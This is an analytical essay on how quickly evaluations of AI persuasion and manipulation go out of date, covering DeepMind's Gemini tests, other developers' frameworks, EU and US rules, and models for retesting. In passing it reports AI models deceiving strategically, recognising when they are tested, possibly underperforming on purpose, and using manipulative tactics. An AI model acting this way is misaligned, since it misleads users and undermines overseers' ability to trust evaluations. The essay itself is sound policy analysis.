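Google examines a version after post-training to find out whether it has improved that much. It considers the version's origin and size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. It may also run lighter forms of its tests for specific dangers. Versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same initial training run, regardless of their names.

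The framework sets no expiry date for results, but time alone can also trigger a test. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google DeepMind describes testing models at regular intervals and after a significant jump in capability. A result should therefore stand only until the next regular test, even without such a jump. DeepMind reviews the framework itself at least once a year.

The company needs a filter like this because it releases models so often. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists ten general-purpose Gemini models with cards dated between 18 November 2025 and 13 October 2026, or about one every five weeks. By comparison, the 2026 experiments with champion debaters took almost seven months of fieldwork.

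### What DeepMind found for Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked with a model that was told to persuade them of a particular position and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. The researchers compared how much opinions changed and how many people were willing to donate to a cause or sign a petition.

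Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better than the flashcards on most measures. The two models did not differ significantly, and DeepMind reported that neither came near the alert threshold.

The experiment was too small to rule out a considerable difference between the two models. With 421 people per model and a yes-or-no outcome near 50 per cent, it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 10 percentage points. If the 421 people were divided equally between the models, the difference would have to be about 14 points for the same chance of detection. This supports Kowal and colleagues' objection that the estimates were too imprecise to show that manipulation had not become more effective.

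Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not it was instructed to persuade. This had little effect on the decision, because DeepMind judges how close a model is to the critical level mainly by whether its manipulation works.

Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful answers. But Kowal and colleagues found that the model, at its low reasoning setting, attempted persuasion on about 90 per cent of extreme topics. The two tests used different tasks, so the results can both be right, but each on its own gives a very different impression of the model's propensity for harmful persuasion.

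Other testers found that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in limited circumstances. DeepMind judged severe harm very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at stealth or at understanding its own situation. Both capabilities may improve in a successor. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three situational-awareness tasks that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its stealth scores hardly changed, so DeepMind's argument still held, but with less support.

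Thresholds can change as well as models. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did not, but by then DeepMind had revised the framework to match real-world harm more closely. Someone comparing the two results might wrongly conclude that the newer model knew less about weapons. The same could happen with manipulation if DeepMind redefines its exploratory level.

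### The study behind the method

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method more fully and applies it to Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. When DeepMind announced the study on 26 March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was four months old and Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro five weeks earlier.

The nine experiments covered policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. In the policy experiments, the model argued for or against a national policy, and participants could then offer to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus to support a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two food supplements. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were invented.

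One group talked with a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. Another talked with a model that had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive or make things up. The control group read one-sided information cards, so the study measures the effect of a conversation compared with reading biased material.

The study reports its results as odds ratios. If 20 of 100 card readers change sides, the odds of changing are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 3.6 raises the odds to 0.9, so about 47 of 100 people who talked with the model would change sides. If only 5 of 100 card readers change sides, the same ratio means about 16 of 100 people who talked with the model would. The increase is 27 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second, so an odds ratio can't be compared directly with the effects in the political experiments.

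On policy, the model was better than the cards at changing opinions and at getting people to agree to sign a petition, but not at getting them to donate, whether or not it was instructed to manipulate. The instruction made no significant difference to these outcomes, although it raised the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent. In finance, people who talked with either version were more likely to change sides and to invest their bonus, and the instructed version was better at strengthening views people already held. The results were weakest in health, where the model without the instruction was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference.

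Results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US. The safety report on Gemini 3 Pro had used only British participants, so its reassuring result was weak evidence about Indian users even when DeepMind published it. King also writes that the company still has to study audio, video and images, and models that can act on a user's behalf. Future tests of those features might give different results even if the underlying model stayed the same.

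### General benchmarks as a substitute for persuasion tests

DeepMind's use of general benchmarks is practical because the company can run them on every version. If a large gain leads to a persuasion test that finds no change, the company has wasted some time and money. Skipping the test because general scores are flat is a more serious error if the model has become more persuasive.

The company's results seem to include an example of the harmless error. Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly better than Gemini 3 Pro across a range of benchmarks, and the average score on a set of AI research tasks, relative to a human solution, rose from 1.04 to 1.27. But the highest odds ratio for changing beliefs was 3.6 for both models. The maximum of several noisy estimates is a crude measure, so this is weak evidence that persuasion had stopped improving, but it suggests that general ability can rise without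 a matching rise in persuasion.

OpenAI's models illustrate the more serious error. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was clearly more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but they would probably count as one model under DeepMind's definition. A check after post-training would have caught the change only if general scores had also risen enough or someone had tested persuasion directly.

GPT-4.1 is a similar case. Fortune reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had released no safety report for it because OpenAI said it wasn't a frontier model. But in Chen and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-4.1 was nearly as persuasive as Claude Sonnet 4 when simply instructed to persuade. A model can be well behind the best models in general ability and still be about as persuasive.

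DeepMind's lighter tests could in principle cover this weakness, but its automated test for manipulation counts manipulative tactics, mostly in conversations with a simulated user. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of tactics didn't reliably predict whether people changed their minds, and that simulated conversations contained more tactics than real ones.

Gains on general benchmarks are therefore a reasonable trigger for a new persuasion test, but a lack of gains is a poor reason to skip one. A change in post-training that affects how a model talks to people should also trigger a test. Even a small experiment comparing the new version with the old one would be more informative than a higher mathematics score.

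### When Gemini models rely on earlier results

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, from December 2025, cites the assessment of Gemini 3 Pro and notes that Flash is less capable. Relying on a stronger model's result makes sense for dangers that grow with general ability, such as help with weapons. It is less convincing for persuasion, because the March 2025 GPT-4o was more persuasive than the much larger GPT-4.5.

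In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported new experiments with people. The model had some ability to influence beliefs and behaviour in one-on-one conversations, but its overall effect was below the alert threshold. The card gives no odds ratio to compare with the earlier 3.6. It acknowledges that test conditions may not reveal everything a model can do, and that people could misuse the model on a large scale. It reports that the model can correctly identify when it is being tested, but couldn't bypass the test's restrictions.

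Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* followed 20 days later, and its frontier safety section refers back to the evaluation of Gemini 3.7 Flash. The framework permits this if DeepMind finds no material increase in capability. With so short a gap, a new human experiment would have delayed the release or finished after it. But if several versions in a row each relied on the one before, small changes could add up between regular tests without any one of them triggering an extra test. The framework calls for comparing every version with the last model that went through a full assessment, which prevents this.

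Outsiders had already raised the problem of relying on results from related models. A Google spokesperson told Fortune in 2025 that the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, worried that versions adapted for particular uses would not get their own results, although they can behave very differently from the original model.

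Gemini 4 Argon began the next generation in October 2026 and, as a new frontier model, needed its own full assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on elicitation and outside testing, and its chapter on weapons discusses whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, treated persuasion as one of four main risk categories. A "medium" rating meant a model could write about as persuasively as a typical human author, such as the writer of an ordinary news article. "High" meant it could persuade as well as someone who can change a whole country's mind, such as a skilled politician. OpenAI rated GPT-4o and o1 medium, the highest rating its rules allowed for release.

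On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its safety framework. Under the new version, a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, including rules for how its models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of covert influence operations.

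Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that it was a mistake to stop while language models were becoming so persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, argued that the change ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states.

OpenAI had a point about measurement, since its main persuasion test had saturated and none of its tests measured repeated exposure. Investigating misuse also produces evidence about real influence that a laboratory can't supply. But that evidence comes only after people have used the model, and an alert threshold is meant to give a warning before then. DeepMind accepts a similar premise, that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can build defences against it. But it concludes only that the danger doesn't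 justify very costly security, and it keeps the tests.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment of the risks it still tracks when a model advances the capability frontier, or when a change in how people can use the model means the old report no longer reasonably applies. Persuasion is no longer one of those risks, so neither event triggers a persuasion test under the framework. But OpenAI has also signed the European code of practice, which covers manipulation.

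Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't have a persuasion threshold either. The February 2026 version focuses on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of AI research, and it covers deception mainly as a means of sabotage. The company's 2024 comparison of Claude models was a research project and never became a condition for release.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy commits it to a risk report every three to six months. Its 2024 policy addressed ageing more explicitly, requiring the company to reassess a model if it was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or if six months' worth of further training and better elicitation had accumulated. The six-month rule covered the case where a result goes out of date while the model stays the same, because people learn to get more out of it. Applied to persuasion, it would have covered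 techniques such as having a second model choose each reply.

Other developers include manipulation in their frameworks. xAI assesses it alongside weapons and hacking. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory names persuasion and manipulation among seven critical risk areas in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

### The European Union's rules

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules on ageing results. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, which has bound developers of new general-purpose models since August 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models in August 2026.

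The safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess for their most capable models. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The chapter emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people can't easily detect. It doesn't set a percentage-point threshold for unacceptable risk, so each company must define and justify its own levels.

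Signatories send the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update it when they have good reason to think that justification no longer holds. The reason can be further training, new tools, more computing power at the time of use, or a serious incident. Better testing methods can also make an update necessary, even if the model hasn't changed. DeepMind uses very similar language in its rule for reassessing new versions, which depends on whether an improvement could "materially undermine" the case for accepting the risk.

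A company must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. An unchanged model's result can therefore stand for more than six months if nothing else undermines it.

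The "similarly safe or safer" category determines when a company can reuse one model's result for another. The company must know the original model, called the reference model, well, which in practice usually means it built that model. It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must not know of any other change that would materially raise the risk.

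The benchmark condition is hard to satisfy convincingly for manipulation, because researchers have no lightweight benchmark that reliably predicts how much a model will influence people. A company that uses general tests runs into the problem of the two GPT-4o versions, while automated counts of manipulative tactics measure propensity and may miss capability. The code does at least require benchmarks relevant to the risk, so an unchanged mathematics score shouldn't be enough.

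Article 5 of the AI Act also bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The ban has applied since February 2025. Akbulut and colleagues point out that it covers only practices that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, so a laboratory result can support a case under Article 5 but can't prove it alone.

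Article 5 doesn't require testing at fixed intervals. But if an update makes a sales chatbot manipulative enough to cause serious losses, the company can't defend itself by showing that the previous version passed its tests.

### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The biggest companies must also publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

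The law defines catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over \$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with mass-casualty weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Political persuasion isn't on that list. The law probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that shifts an election by two points through millions of separate conversations, however harmful the result.

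SB 53 covers one kind of deception. A developer must report to the state if its model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this. The rule applies however old the developer's test results are, because it concerns what the model does in use.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 under an agreement with legislators to amend it to be much like California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The agreed text also focuses on catastrophic harm, so it doesn't require persuasion tests.

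At the federal level, companies have made voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines follow from an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. The commitments don't specify a persuasion test or a maximum age for results, but an auditor could check whether a company followed its own rule for retesting. That would be useful for a rule like DeepMind's, which depends heavily on the company's judgement of what counts as a material change.

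### Acting on evidence that lags

The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 governments, describes the problem behind all these rules as an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments that act early may lock in ineffective or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first.

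The report describes two kinds of response. In an early warning system, new evidence of a risk triggers precautions that a company has already planned. DeepMind's alert threshold works this way, so it fails if the company doesn't run the test that would produce the evidence. The other approach requires developers to show that a model is acceptably safe before they release it. The EU code is closer to this, since a signatory needs a current justification for each model, but someone still has to decide whether an old persuasion study is good enough to support that justification.

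The International AI Safety Report added two shorter updates in late 2025, between its first edition and the one in February 2026, because yearly editions had proved too slow. The 2026 edition finds good experimental evidence that AI can change beliefs but little sign so far that people use it for large-scale manipulation. While evidence of such use remains scarce, bans that depend on proven harm will rarely apply, and companies will have most of the responsibility for noticing a change through their own tests.

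### The rules compared

| Framework or law | Covers persuasion or manipulation? | What triggers a new test | How long a result may stand | When a successor may rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Yes, at an exploratory level | A new frontier model, a later version with a material gain that could undermine the case for accepting its risks, or the next regular test | Until the next regular test; the framework gives no interval | When DeepMind finds no such gain, until the next regular test |
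| OpenAI (April 2025) | No longer a tracked category | Nothing for persuasion | No rule for persuasion | No rule for persuasion |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No threshold | Nothing for persuasion; a risk report on other dangers every three to six months | No rule for persuasion | No rule for persuasion |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for the most capable models | A new model, or a change or new evidence that undermines the justification | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions such as an unchanged model | When it is "similarly safe or safer" |
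| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Bans manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | No testing rule | The ban applies at all times | An earlier result gives no exemption |
| California, SB 53 | Not persuasion; some deception of developers | A new or substantially modified model, for catastrophic risks | No fixed limit; yearly review of the framework | No specific rule |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Not persuasion | Similar to California | Similar to California | No specific rule |
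| White House accord | No persuasion test in the announced deadlines | None announced; outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | None announced | None announced |

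## What may be inferred from an old result

An official or auditor who has only an old persuasion study must decide how much of it applies to the models now in use. That depends on whether the study found that a model persuaded people, found that it failed to, measured how often it refused, or examined how people respond to arguments. These four kinds of result go out of date differently, and there is now enough evidence to test a rule for each.

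### When a model persuaded people

If a model changed people's minds in an evaluation, a more capable successor can usually do at least as well. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call such a result a lower bound. A model that has manipulated people in a controlled experiment certainly has that ability, so precautions must at least match it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) write that a measured capability, unlike a measured limitation, doesn't expire, because later models add to it.

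The safest minimum to assume from an old study is the bottom of its margin of error. In the November revision of their paper, Hackenburg and colleagues put Claude's lead over professional fundraisers at 14.7 pence of a £1 bonus, with a 95 per cent range of 11.3 to 18.1. A cautious reader would assume a lead of about 11 pence. Even that may be slightly too high, since the team's first published estimate from the same experiment was 10.8.

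New refusals are the clearest exception to this rule. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the extreme positions that earlier models from the same companies had often argued for. They could probably still do it if someone trained the refusals away, as researchers did with GPT-4o, so the lower bound applies to the model's capability, not to what an ordinary user will get from it. The old model may also still be available. A developer can withdraw a closed model, but anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight one, so its result remains a minimum for what a determined campaigner can use, even if every newer model refuses.

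A newer model can also do worse than its predecessor when given a particular instruction. GPT-5 had a lower estimate than GPT-4.1 when researchers told both to use facts and evidence, so the rule is more reliable for each model's best performance than for its performance with a single prompt.

An old result also depends on its setting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the covert group had 92,308 sessions with the chatbot, but each person averaged only 3.0 conversations that mentioned universal basic income if the chatbot was arguing for it, and 1.8 if it was arguing against it. A large effect in conversations that participants were paid to have is therefore a minimum for later models in similar conversations, but not for models in everyday use.

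### When a model failed to persuade

A failure is evidence about one model, tested in one way on one date. That evidence becomes weaker with each release and whenever someone finds a better way to use the old model. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from computer security, in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of software flaws in one test. Other researchers then built better software around the same model, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try again.

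In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a small Llama model became as persuasive as the older GPT-4o once a second model chose its replies. The small model's original score therefore understated how persuasive it could be, even with no new release. In early studies, AI did no better than people or lost to skilled debaters. In 2026 it did better than champions, although the tasks and rules had changed along with the models.

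A small experiment that finds no significant effect may have missed a large one. The covert-persuasion experiment is more informative because it was more precise. The estimated effect was 0.034 standard deviations, with an upper limit of 0.069, which is less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up, so this result should hold for longer than one in which the model argued badly. But a company could still tell its chatbot to raise the subject more aggressively.

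Barnett and Thiergart allow a further exception for misuse. Here testers need to find only what people could get the model to do, so their failure to elicit a harmful ability is stronger evidence if they are better at eliciting it than any attacker. They might, for example, have a version without safety training or be free to train the model for the task. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard. For persuasion, a reassuring result deserves more weight if the researchers trained the model to persuade, tried several instructions and let it choose among candidate replies.

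### When the finding is a rate of lying, refusal or manipulation

A model's measured propensity is a poor guide to its successor's, whether it was high or low. In 2025, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a newsletter from the research group FAR.AI, reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 attempted harmful persuasion much less often than the models the group had first tested. By February 2026, Kowal and colleagues had found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. A reader who had expected all three companies' next models to behave well would have been right about OpenAI and Anthropic but wrong about Google, and couldn't have known beforehand which company would be the exception.

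Many old studies can't support even a weak inference of this kind. Akbulut and colleagues point out that earlier persuasion experiments did not record how often models used manipulative cues. An old rate helps researchers choose what to test next. But when an automated retest of three models costs \$16, they have little reason to infer a current refusal rate from an old one.

### When the finding is about people or mechanisms

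Some explanations of why AI persuades people have held up better than others. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* linked persuasion to the number of factual claims a model makes, and Hackenburg and colleagues found the same link with newer models. Schoenegger and colleagues attributed part of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advantage over people to emphatic words such as "absolutely", but in the 2026 experiments, AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders and was still more persuasive. The earlier study used a quiz and the 2026 experiments used political conversations, so emphatic words may still have contributed to the AI's advantage in the quiz.

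A finding that also holds for human persuaders probably depends on the listener, so it is more likely to hold when the model changes. The number of claims is one example, because it predicted differences among the human groups about as well as among the AI ones. The fading of opinions is another, since the human persuaders' effect also shrank over the following months, from 7.3 points to 0.4.

People can change too, and may learn to distrust chatbots or get better at noticing false claims. They were bad at noticing false claims in 2026, when the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied. Findings like these need an occasional spot check with a new model and new participants.

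### Iacono's classes of claim and reporting practices

Iacono similarly sorts claims by how much each depends on having a current model. The examples in the table are from persuasion research.

| Class of claim | Example | When it may change | What authors should do at a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | One model persuades better than another | After a major release or a change in the test setup | Give model details and dates, note newer models at acceptance, and test one if the conclusion could change |
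| Behaviour of a product in use | How often a chatbot refuses | After a change in the product, its policies or how people reach it | Report the full configuration and any visible refusals or rerouting, and name the changes that should prompt a retest |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | More claims mean more persuasion | Varies | Retest typical failures or borderline cases, and say which mechanism should carry over |
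| Effects on people and institutions | Changed opinions fade | Often slowly | Keep the model details, and consider whether the effect depends on capability or product design |

Iacono puts claims that "AI can" and claims that "AI cannot" in the same class. For persuasion it is better to separate them, because a "can" claim usually remains true as a minimum, while a "cannot" claim may stop being true.

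Iacono also recommends six practices for authors:

1. State which class the main claim belongs to, and so how current its evidence has to be.
2. Publish "Model Facts", including the exact version, dates, instructions, settings and tools.
3. When the journal accepts the paper, add a dated note on newer models and other changes since the data were collected, and say which conclusions they might affect.
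4. For a claim that matters and is likely to change, plan a "sentinel bridge" in advance. This is a small, carefully chosen part of the study that the authors rerun on a successor.
5. Leave the original analysis intact and publish the rerun as a dated addition, whatever it finds.
6. Set a date or event for the next review, and write about the tested model on the date of the test instead of about "AI".

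Iacono followed these practices in the same paper. It explains that no rerun was needed because the findings depend on publication records, and it sets a review for no later than 17 July 2027.

The sentinel bridge suits a test made of questions better than an experiment with people. A researcher can learn a good deal from just the 20 hardest questions. But if changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, 100 conversations with each of two models give a margin of error of about 5.5 points on the difference between them. A bridge for a persuasion experiment would need several hundred people per model to be useful. Nobody has tested whether small bridges predict the results of full reruns, or whether two reviewers would put the same claim in the same class.

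### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist of 13 items, called VERSIO-AI, for papers that test a named model on a practical task.

| Part | What authors report |
|---|---|
| Identity (items 1–3) | The exact model version, the provider and means of access, and the dates of testing |
| Choice and comparison (items 4–6) | Why they chose that model from its family, whether their claim is about the best models or only models of that class, and what they compared it with |
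| Configuration (items 7–11) | Reasoning mode and effort, tools, surrounding software and number of turns, and prompting |
| Evaluation and interpretation (items 12–13) | Sampling settings and number of runs, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence |

The three core items are the model version (1), the scope of the claim (5) and, where it applies, the reasoning mode (7). Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it lacks any of them. Authors could cover all three in about two sentences. A separate specification of the checklist instead bases rejection on the model version and the test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor haven't yet reconciled the two rules.

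The date seems too important to leave out of the core, because without it a reader can't tell which version of a changing system the researchers used or what else was available. A persuasion study could also satisfy all 13 items with little detail about its participants or how long they talked. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a checklist with another useful item, a plan for replicating the work after the developer withdraws the model.

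Nobody has validated either Iacono's scheme or VERSIO-AI as an expiry schedule. Iacono says this explicitly about the classes of claim. VERSIO-AI is still a draft open for comment, and it covers only disclosure, so a perfectly documented study of a model as old as GPT-3.5 would pass.

### An invented safety margin

Setting an expiry date for an old result requires an assumption about how fast AI persuasion is improving. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds and keeping a conservative safety margin. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that developers can't run evaluations constantly, so the margin has to cover any improvement before the next one.

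All the numbers in the following example are invented. A study finds that a model moves people by 9 points, with a standard error of 0.7. The best available model becomes more persuasive by 0.2 points a month, and the standard error of that growth rate is 0.15. A regulator considers 14 points dangerous. If $L$ is the number of months since the tested model's release, the upper bound on what the best current model can do is

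$$U(L) = 9 + 0.2L + 1.64\sqrt{0.7^2 + (0.15L)^2}$$

The first two terms are the expected effect. The square root combines the uncertainty in the measurement with the uncertainty in the growth, which increases every month. Multiplying by 1.64 leaves a 5 per cent chance that the true effect is above the bound, provided the assumptions are right.

The bound is 10.1 points at release, 12.1 after six months, 13.7 after ten and 14.1 after eleven, so it passes the danger level of 14 in the eleventh month. The expected effect alone wouldn't reach that level until the twenty-fifth month.

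Most of that time may pass before the study is published. If the tested model is 281 days old at publication, which is Iacono's median, about six weeks would be left.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed growth.

| Assumed growth (points a month) | Month in which the bound passes 14 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20th |
| 0.1 | 14th |
| 0.2 | 11th |
| 0.3 | 9th |
| 0.45 | 7th |

The evidence doesn't settle which row is right. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4o gives a rate of about 0.45 points a month, while a rough comparison of the large British experiments of 2025 and 2026 gives about 0.1. General measures of AI progress aren't much more reliable. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes how an attempt to forecast AI milestones failed because testing methods had changed and new versions of benchmarks didn't always keep the old scale.

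Quadrupling the number of participants in the original experiment would halve the standard error to 0.35 but add less than two weeks to the time the result remains usable. Halving the uncertainty about growth, from 0.15 to 0.075, would add almost four months. Money would therefore be better spent on measuring the trend than on measuring one model very precisely.

The method fails if a model's ability jumps suddenly, because the formula assumes steady growth. If new training added 3.5 points soon after release, as the difference between the two GPT-4o versions suggests it could, the bound would pass 14 in the second month, while the schedule still showed nine months to go. A new prompt can also cause a jump. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people told them to work step by step. Barnett and Thiergart add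 that a dangerous ability may appear at the same time as its supposed warning sign, in which case no interval between tests is short enough to give warning.

A regulator could always allow 3.5 points for jumps. In this example, the result would then expire about six weeks after the model's release, before most studies appear. Companies face the same trade-off but rarely publish their figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises DeepMind for this omission.

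### Four policies for retesting

The cost of retesting depends on the test. Automated tests are cheap. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), a study of whether persuading an AI agent changes its later work, puts the cost of a complete rerun at several hundred dollars. Detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 1,400 human participants. If each talks for nine minutes at £12 an hour, the rate Hackenburg and colleagues paid their ordinary online persuaders, the conversations cost about £2,500. At the same rate, the conversations needed to detect a 1-point difference cost about £22,600. Questionnaires, recruitment fees and staff are extra, as are expert opponents such as the canvassers, who earned £140 an hour.

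The simplest policy is a fixed expiry date, such as six months after the test. Anyone can check a date, and a company can't argue about whether its latest update was important. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examines DeepMind's argument that its models couldn't secretly work against their developers, recommends that reviewers ask how long such an argument remains valid and why. It also calls for a statement of what behaviour would invalidate the argument.

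A fixed expiry date will be wrong in many cases. If the date is based on growth of 0.2 points a month and the true rate is 0.45, the result stays in force four months too long. If the model hasn't changed, a small developer has to pay for a new test that will probably give the same result. A fixed date also gives a finding about fading opinions the same lifespan as a ranking of models. It works better as a backstop to other triggers. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, proposes using it this way.

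Retesting at each major release ties the schedule more closely to what makes results go out of date. But it is hard to decide which releases are major, because an update to a model that keeps its name can matter more than a release under a new one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators define in advance what should trigger a retest, including saturation, contamination and changes to the model. Iacono objects that a full rerun after every release would be expensive and often unnecessary.

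Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Suppose 5 of 100 releases are above the danger level, and a test catches 80 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Testing all 100 would produce about nine alarms, five of them false, and miss one dangerous model. A large company can rerun the test after an alarm. A small company that adapts an open model every month might instead have to delay a product with a few hundred users. Regulators could exempt developers with few users, but then a campaign might choose an exempt model.

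A standing panel would repeat the same experiment at regular intervals, with new participants each time, and include anchor models from earlier rounds so that it could measure the growth rate directly. With 1,000 people talking to a year-old anchor and 1,000 to its successor, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points, or 0.075 points a month. This is the improvement that adds almost four months in the example, and the conversations would cost about £3,600. Of the four policies, this seems the best value. A public body could run the panel and let small developers submit their models.

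The main objection is that anchor models are withdrawn. Dong and colleagues examined 20,575 papers on language processing that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, developers had shut down one or more of the models used in 34 per cent of these papers. In medicine, *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found a median of 538 days between a paper's publication and the retirement of its model. Some models become unavailable much sooner. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of its 15 models could no longer be queried in August 2026, about two months after testing.

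A panel could use open-weight anchors, which the researchers can store themselves, or run an old closed anchor alongside its replacement for one round before the old one becomes unavailable. Each replacement adds error. If the panel used only one instruction, researchers might also mistake a model's poor response to that instruction for a lack of progress, so the panel would need several instructions and more participants. Developers might learn the panel's topics and train their models to be less persuasive only on those topics.

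The strictest policy is to presume that a new model is dangerous until a test shows otherwise. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* favours a similar default and cites DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, under which an old approval lapses after specified changes unless the applicant shows that it still holds. The strictest policy misses the fewest dangerous models, but in the invented example it would also hold back 95 harmless ones. If clearance required a months-long contest with human experts, many models would have successors before they were cleared.

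If Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failure to persuade is weak evidence of safety, no test can fully overturn the presumption, and it becomes a ban. A regulator would have to accept less than full proof of safety, such as an upper bound below 14 points under a fixed list of instructions and training methods. Large companies could meet that standard more easily than small ones. Independent researchers might struggle to check the results. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that without funding for model access, a few rich laboratories with close ties to industry could dominate published evaluations. The presumption is easiest to defend when delay would matter little and the harm would be hard to reverse, as with a new chatbot that a campaign wants to launch in the last week before an election.
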